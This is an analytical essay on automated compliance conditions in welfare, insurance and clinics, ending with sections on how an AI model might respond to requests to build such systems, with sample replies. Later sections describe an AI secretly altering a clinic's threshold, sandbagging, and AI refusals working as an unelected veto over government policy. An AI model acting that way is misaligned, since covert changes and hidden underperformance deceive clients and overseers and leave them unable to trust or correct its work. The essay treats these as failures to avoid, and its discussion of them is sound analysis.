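Keeping the service going during an appeal costs money. Suppose a benefit pays $400 a month, appeals take two months, and 27 out of 100 succeed. Australian officials rejected the same proportion of reports from providers. Continuing to pay would cost the agency $58,400 for the 73 people who lose, while stopping payment would withhold $21,600 from the 27 who win. The agency would lose more, but it can absorb the loss, whereas a claimant without savings may be evicted before winning. Deciding appeals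 in two weeks would cut both amounts by about three quarters.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) rates appeals from 0 to 3. An appeal gets 1 if it leaves the burden and costs on the recipient, 2 if it suspends the sanction during review, and 3 only if the state also bears the cost of its errors.

### When does human review correct errors?

According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect.

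Several studies support that view. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked.

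The best evidence of reviewers catching errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and a learned model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model's estimate of one risk is high enough, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff responded.

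Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the system flagged in this way, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the system had understated and about 30% of the rest.

The result is less reassuring for compliance systems, where false flags are the errors that hurt claimants. The hotline staff acted on most of the false flags, although some of the families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

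De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did as well as they did because they could hear the caller's account, could open the original records and had time to read them, and had learned the job before the model arrived. The study could not test these explanations separately, but they fit the bail and Australian results. Australian officers who rejected providers' reports had spoken to the job seeker, so they had information the software lacked. By contrast, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that officials who hear benefit appeals often defer to the system or have no other basis for a decision.

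Reviewers may defer to fixed rules too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that supports decisions about benefits. According to a public register, the caseworker has the final say, but the paper calls this a "shaky reassurance", partly because staff may assume that software which "implements the law" must be right.

Proper review also takes time. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1.37 million suspensions that Australian providers issued in a year would take about 343,000 hours, or the work of roughly 200 full-time staff. An agency with 27 reviewers would have two minutes for each case, and the reviewers would probably approve nearly every suspension.

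*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to discourage reviewers from automatically approving software's recommendations. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, then explain in writing why they agree or disagree with it. Managers can limit caseloads and audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the software.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* judges whether oversight is real by how often reviewers reject the software's advice. A reviewer who never rejects it is a useful warning sign, but the bail study shows that frequent rejections can make decisions worse. A better test would mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and count both the errors they catch and the correct results they overturn. An agency should not assume that its reviewers will improve with practice. Researchers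 writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

### Less data and an end date

More data may add little accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite research on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each person, and a simple formula that used two of them performed almost as well.

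A fixed rule usually needs even less data. A CPAP insurer needs to know whether the patient met the usage requirement, but not when they went to bed each night. A driving device could calculate a score and then delete the locations. People need details to contest a result, so the patient or driver could keep the full log and choose whether to release it for an appeal.

A condition should also expire unless the institution can show that it still works. Australia's software kept cancelling payments for two years after the law changed, and a fixed renewal date might have prompted someone to check the software against the law sooner. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend regular public reports that prompt agencies to reconsider whether a system's benefits still justify its harms. If the renewal date passes without a decision, the penalties should stop and the service should continue, so that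 claimants don't suffer for the agency's delay.

### A trial run in which nobody loses anything

An institution can run the whole system on real people for several months without changing anyone's service, and record whom it would have cut off. Staff then contact random samples of those who failed and those who passed to find out what they actually did.

The sample must be large enough to compare groups. If staff reach 400 people who failed and find that 30% had complied, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. If only 40 of the 400 belong to a minority group, the margin for that group is about 14 points, so staff would need to contact more of its members.

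| What to measure in each group | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|
| Compliant people whom the system fails | The rate exceeds a limit set beforehand in any group |
| Exempt people whom it does not identify | Many would have lost the service |
| People who fail every month | Staff cannot find and correct the cause |
| Target outcome for those who pass and fail | People who pass do no better |
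| Known errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers approve most of them |

The institution should set these limits before it sees any results, because it will be reluctant to abandon a system it has paid for. It should also stop using the system if a group that receives only reminders does just as well.

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a learned model that selected welfare applications for investigation, after a pilot on real applications. According to the City of Amsterdam, the model used 15 pieces of data, and an employee checked the applications it selected. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city found bias in testing and revised the model, but some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. According to Pulitzer Center, the city had followed emerging best practice and spent heavily, but found the model neither fair nor effective.

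The training data may have been part of the problem. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the past cases used to train the model were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of people on the benefit. The pilot also affected applicants, since those who scored above 0.56 were sent for further investigation. The city could have first run a trial in which scores had no effect on applicants.

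Such a trial cannot measure gaming or deterrence, because the score does not affect the people being scored. It may also exaggerate procedural losses, because some people will not bother to send proof. If the system passes, the next step could be a small experiment that randomly assigns some people to a mild, reversible consequence.

### Systems that predict non-compliance

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, argues for a presumption against machine-learned predictions. The presumption covers using a model to refuse appointments to patients who are predicted to miss them, but not fixed rules such as Medicare's four-hour test or Australia's demerits.

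The paper makes seven objections to such systems. The first is that a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision. Two patients may be equally likely to miss an appointment, one because the bus is unreliable and the other because they are moving to another city. A lift would help only the first patient. The data may also measure the wrong thing, for example if a clinic records patients who arrive ten minutes late as absent.

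Models can also fail when institutions use them on a new population. Some courts adopted a risk tool even though the rate of violent reoffending in their jurisdictions was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data, and they detained too many people as a result. Even with suitable data, individual behaviour is hard to predict.

The fifth objection is that errors fall unequally. If two groups miss appointments at different rates, a model whose scores mean the same thing in both groups generally cannot also have equal false-alarm rates. Sixth, people need an explanation and a proper review to contest a prediction, and providing these uses up much of the money automation was meant to save. Finally, people may game the model.

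Wang and colleagues tested these objections on eight systems and found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection. "Partial" can mean that the evidence came from a similar system or from the researchers' own analysis. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all the evidence was partial. The results are better grounds for suspecting new systems than for concluding that every one must fail. Wang and colleagues therefore ask developers to show how their systems avoid these flaws, and expect more from systems that impose serious burdens or leave people little choice.

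A clinic that uses predictions to offer lifts could meet that demand fairly easily, because its mistakes do little harm. An agency that withdraws a benefit from people it predicts will break a rule would have much more to justify. It would also hide its errors, since it could never observe whether the people it cut off would have complied.

Removing a model does not guarantee better decisions, as the bail judges' record shows. Wang and colleagues suggest several replacements, including simple published categories and, for scarce services, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery for clinic appointments would give some appointments to people who don't turn up, but nobody would miss out on one because of a forecast about them.

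### Do safeguards make a bad policy look respectable?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. An official who approves the software's mistake may take the blame for it, and where review happens only on request, the person harmed has to ask for it. Other safeguards raise the same worry. For example, clearer letters and a grace period could make it easier to defend Australia's penalties, which welfare groups want the government to abolish.

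Green's answer is to require scrutiny before an agency adopts a system. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. A system that failed a test would not start. Amsterdam's decision shows that a government can act on a bad result, but an agency has no good reply to the objection if it cannot name any result that would make it stop.

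Sometimes the officials who build a system have no power to reject the policy behind it. Congress wrote Medicaid's work requirement into law, so state officials must apply it even if they think it is wrong. A second check by phone would still keep some people insured while opponents campaign for repeal. It might also weaken that campaign by leaving fewer examples of people harmed. States could reduce that risk by publishing how many compliant people still lose coverage.

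## How should an AI respond when asked to design one?

Officials, insurers and clinics may ask an AI model to write the software that applies a condition. The model then settles details that the client never mentioned, such as what happens when a record is missing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish two documents with rules that bear on such requests, one about how their models should behave and another about what customers may use them for.

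### What the developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a statement of values Anthropic uses to train Claude, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Claude should normally follow a business's instructions without being told the reasons, as a new employee would, but the more harm the instructions could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the business. Claude should consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are.

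The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Stopping someone's benefits is not among them, so Claude has to use judgment. Businesses may not turn Claude against the basic interests of its users, but a claimant whose file an agency processes is usually not a user. Claude should care about the claimant's wellbeing, but it works for the agency.

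OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Wrongly removing thousands of people from a benefit could fit that description. But the phrase appears beside manipulation and damage to civic participation, so OpenAI may have meant political exclusion.

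OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". That is reasonable to expect of most car insurers, whose customers can go elsewhere, but not of a welfare agency, because claimants have no other agency to go to. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to these principles.

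The rules for customers are more specific. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists cancelling insurance, discontinuing treatment and suspending public benefits among its high-risk uses. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | No scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No evaluating or classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits |
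| High-stakes decisions | A qualified person must review the model's recommendation and be able to change it | No automation without human review |
| Telling the person that AI was involved | Required | Not required by this policy |
| Fixed rules that need no judgment from the model | Exempt from review | No stated exemption |
| Decisions wholly in the person's favour | Exempt from review when paying an insurance claim, approving or granting healthcare, or granting or continuing a public benefit, if the law allows | No stated exemption |

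Anthropic's exemption for fixed rules leaves a gap. If Claude reads a claimant's file and recommends suspension, an official must review the recommendation. But the review requirement seems not to apply if Claude writes a program that suspends everyone who misses a check-in, because Claude then makes no judgment about any individual. A program of this kind produced Australia's unlawful cancellations.

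OpenAI's wording is broader, since a customer who asks a model to write that program is arguably using the model to automate a high-stakes action. But it also seems to require a person to review automatic approvals, which would slow down the checks that spare people paperwork. Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions is better on this point.

Anthropic has also widened its review rule. An earlier revision, *Usage policy update*, limited the rule to output that consumers would see and excluded dealings between businesses. The rule now applies to anyone who uses Claude for these recommendations, including an agency with an internal tool.

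### How models have behaved

Models do not always follow their developers' rules, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge this about Claude. The closest evidence on how models respond to requests to design these systems comes from tests of whether they write biased code.

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models an example of an unbiased scoring function and asked them to write a similar one for hiring, university admission or priority for medical treatment. The instructions listed relevant facts about each person alongside traits such as gender, race, age, parents' income or insurance status. A model could ignore those traits or award points for them.

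Most of the models favoured university applicants whose parents had a PhD and a high income. They showed less bias on gender and race, which earlier researchers had studied more, though in the medical task most favoured women and Black patients. They did worse at writing test cases. When the researchers asked for an example of someone at high risk of HIV, the models often described a Black man.

The researchers' overall score combines *R*, the share of responses that leave out the sensitive trait, with *E*, a measure of how evenly the other responses treat different groups. Both run from 0 to 1:

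FairScore = *R* + *E* − *RE*

For writing functions, the models scored between 0.63 and 0.93, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.86. These scores may be less good than they look, because a model would also score 0.86 if it used the trait in 40% of its programs and, in those, gave one of two groups five times as many points as the other (*R* = 0.6, *E* = 0.65). An agency needs only one program, and all its claimants would be subject to whichever one it got.

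These models are now old. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and most of the others were small versions of Llama, Mistral, CodeGemma and Qwen. *Bias Unveiled* (2024) found severe social bias in code from four models, and *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) still found it in all four models that it tested.

Even a program that ignores race and income can suspend people's access without hearing their side. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A similar test could give a model a benefits law and a specification that omits one of the law's exemptions, then record whether the model points out the omission before writing the code.

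### A response in steps

An AI should first find out what people could lose, who would lose it and what the condition is for. Much the same questions help to judge whether a condition is coercive. The request will often answer these questions, and Askell and colleagues warn against asking for more clarification than a task needs. If a missing answer would not change the design, the AI can state an assumption and carry on.

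When the stakes are low and people can easily refuse, the AI should help as well as it can. For example, if a café wants to reward customers for walking, the AI should help design the scheme without lecturing the owner about coercion.

If people depend on the service, the AI should still help, but it should propose protections and tell the client what it has changed and why. The client may have good reasons to reject some changes. For example, an agency might already have a team that phones people before stopping a payment, so a second call would waste time.

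The AI should decline any part of the job that is covert, unlawful or meant to make eligible people give up. The last is hard to recognise, since few clients will describe their aim that way. A short deadline for replies could be an honest attempt to save time, but a client who asks to test a hundred versions of a letter and keep the one that gets the fewest replies is trying to stop people from replying.

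If the AI declines any part of the request, it should say so. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which may keep its reasons to itself but must not pretend to have done the work. They rule out "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing poor work and presenting it as the model's best.

Secretly loosening a rule to help the people affected can end up hurting them. Suppose an AI disapproves of a clinic's 80% compliance cut-off and writes 70% into the code without telling anyone. Patients who score between 70% and 80% keep their care for a while. But when an auditor finds the discrepancy, the clinic may discharge them all at once, and it will have reason to distrust the rest of the program. Until then, nobody can object to the change, because nobody knows about it. An AI that thought the clinic too lenient could raise the cut-off to 90% in the same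 way.

An AI probably has the most influence over what the client leaves open. Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a client instructs. Suppose 200 clinics with 500 patients each ask for the same program, none mentions missing data, and 5% of patients have missing records. If the AI treats a missing record as a failure, 5,000 patients fail because of a choice that no clinic made. Askell and colleagues suggest an exercise that suits this problem well, in which Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and looks for the best response to all of them.

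### An insurer wants an opt-in driving discount

A car insurer asks for a phone app that scores volunteers' driving and gives them up to 20% off. Drivers who refuse will keep paying the ordinary price. They can lose only a discount, the choice is free for most of them, and safer driving is a good purpose, so the AI should help fully. It might reply:

> Here is the scoring code, with a draft consent screen. Customers get 5% off for joining and up to another 15% off depending on their score, so nobody pays more than the ordinary price. The weights for braking, speeding and phone use are provisional, and you should fit them to your claims data before launch. The app can't tell a driver from a passenger, so I added a button for trips the customer didn't drive. The app deletes locations once it has calculated the score. If you want to keep or sell them, you'll have to disclose that on the consent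 screen.

The reply contains no general warnings about surveillance, because the insurer has already dealt with the main worry by asking for volunteers. A competent engineer would make the remarks about passengers and locations anyway.

Pricing an insurance policy is a high-risk use under Anthropic's rules, but the app applies a fixed formula. If the insurer instead had Claude read each driver's log and recommend a price, a qualified person would have to review the recommendation, and the insurer would have to tell drivers it had used AI.

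The answer would change if the insurer planned to raise its ordinary price when the app launches. Suppose a $1,000 policy goes up to $1,400. A driver with a perfect score would then pay $1,120 and a driver who refuses monitoring would pay $1,400, so both would pay more than before. The AI should point out that most customers would experience this as a penalty for refusing, and ask whether customers with little money could find another insurer.

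### A clinic wants to drop patients below 80%

A clinic's patients use an app to log each daily dose of a medicine. The clinic asks for code that discharges anyone whose monthly score falls below 80%. Patients could lose their treatment, and in a 30-day month seven unlogged days are enough to fail. The clinic has not said what the rule is for. A suitable reply would be:

> I've built a weekly report that lists patients below 80% so a nurse can call them. Someone who takes every dose but loses their phone for a week would be on that list, so the report shows missed doses and days without data separately. I haven't written the automatic discharge. A clinician can record a discharge after speaking to the patient, and the program will then produce a letter explaining the reason and how to object. What is the 80% rule meant to achieve? If you need to free up appointments, a list of patients who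 have stopped attending would do that more directly.

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients, of whom 150 average 90% adherence and 50 average 40%. The clinic's overall average is 77.5%. If it discharges the 50, its average rises to 90%, even though no patient has taken any more doses. A clinic that is paid or ranked by its average would have a strong reason to do this, and the AI should decline to help choose whom to drop for that purpose.

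If the medicine is scarce and other patients are waiting for it, the clinic has a better case. The AI could then help write a rule under which a clinician offers a patient's place to the next person after several failed attempts to reach that patient.

Refusing to write the discharge code will not prevent much by itself, since a programmer at the clinic could add it in a few minutes. But that programmer, or a manager, would then have to decide to discharge patients without speaking to them, after the AI had explained what was wrong with doing so.

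### A welfare agency wants automatic suspension

A welfare agency asks for software that suspends a claimant's payment after one missed weekly check-in. Claimants could lose the money they live on, and they cannot take their business elsewhere. The AI could answer:

> I can build the check-in system, the reminders and a list of missed check-ins for your officers. I have not made missed check-ins stop payments automatically. If they did, and 2% of check-ins failed for reasons you would accept, such as illness or an app fault, about 65% of claimants would be suspended unjustifiably at least once in a year. Instead, the payment continues while an officer tries to reach the person, and stops only when the officer records a decision and a reason. Which law authorises the suspension? If it says officers "may" suspend a payment, the screen must have officers record whether suspension is appropriate,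 as well as whether the person had an excuse.

The 65% comes from 1 − 0.98⁵², which assumes failures are independent from week to week. Acting only after two consecutive missed check-ins would reduce the figure to about 2% under the same assumption.

The agency will want to know how much staff time this would take. With 10,000 claimants, officers would have about 200 excusable failures to handle each week, on top of the inexcusable ones. At 15 minutes each, that is 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. The software could reduce the work by accepting straightforward excuses itself. Wrongly accepting an excuse would cost the agency some money but would not leave anyone without an income.

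### Should an AI second-guess an elected government?

If a few models write most of a government's software, their refusals could amount to a veto by the companies that make them. Voters can remove a government whose welfare policy they dislike, but they did not elect these companies and cannot remove them. A model that refused to write software enforcing a work rule this year could refuse to write software paying a new benefit next year. OpenAI is wary of giving its models this kind of role. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

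Most of this objection is right. An AI should not refuse to work on Medicaid's 80-hour rule just because it thinks the rule is unwise. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to share its opinions on contested political topics by default, and whether poor adults should have to work for health insurance is one.

The steps mainly concern how an agency carries out a policy, which legislators often leave open. An AI can serve a legislature better by asking what the law requires than by obeying the agency. When Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may", the department's software kept cancelling payments as before. An AI that asked what the new word required would have been upholding Parliament's decision.

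The case is harder when a statute clearly requires automatic suspension after one missed check-in, because officials then have no power to accept the AI's changes. If the law is public, and people can challenge it in court and vote out those who passed it, the AI should generally build the system it requires. It should also estimate how many people the system will wrongly suspend, and add whatever protections the statute permits. But if the statute only allows suspension, the agency is choosing to suspend people without review, and the AI can reasonably decline to automate that choice.

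The developer's own terms could still prohibit the work. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes decisions without human review, even where the law requires it, but may grant approved partners an exception. Anthropic may also agree on different restrictions with some government customers. Having accountable people negotiate such terms in advance is better than having a model improvise them, but claimants will only know the terms if somebody publishes them.

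An AI cannot decide every case by checking whether the system is lawful. In some countries a legislature could lawfully deny food aid to an unpopular minority, and an AI should refuse to help with that. There may also be no law that covers the case. A commentary from the University of Oxford describes how the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

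The department had insisted on being free to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government pointed out that this left a gap, because US law does not clearly ban mass surveillance in all circumstances. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department, which signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Refusals from every capable supplier would have come much closer to stopping it.

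### Does helping make the AI complicit?

Some opponents of these systems would say the AI should not help at all. Harsh policies used to need the cooperation of many clerks, some of whom would stall or resign. Askell and colleagues make a similar argument about illegitimate seizures of power, and ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that could refuse. A benefits rule is much less serious, but software can replace reluctant clerks there too.

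One reply is that the agency would otherwise build something worse. Whether this justifies helping depends on how likely a refusal is to stop the project. Suppose the system would wrongly suspend 1,000 people a month without the AI's changes and 300 with them. If a refusal has probability *p* of stopping the project, refusing does less harm only if

1,000(1 − *p*) < 300

so *p* must be above 70%. One model's refusal will seldom be that effective when the agency can use another model or its own programmers.

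This calculation holds only if the AI's help does not change how many people the system checks. If the AI makes checks so cheap that the agency applies them to four times as many people, the improved version wrongly suspends 1,200 people a month, more than the crude one would have. An AI should therefore try to find out whether the software will replace an existing check or make a new one possible.

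An AI can use the claim that somebody else would do the job worse to excuse almost anything, including writing a letter designed to go unanswered. That is a good reason for it to decline the covert, unlawful and deliberately exclusionary parts of a job without weighing whether somebody else would do them worse.

These replies only partly answer the objection. Askell and colleagues treat harm that people do with Claude's help as generally less serious than harm Claude does directly, but they still give it weight. An AI that builds a suspension system shares responsibility for the errors it could foresee, much as a human engineer would. It can justify helping if its protections make a real difference to claimants. If the agency rejects all of those protections, or wants the estimate of wrongful suspensions removed from the documentation, the AI should decline the whole job.
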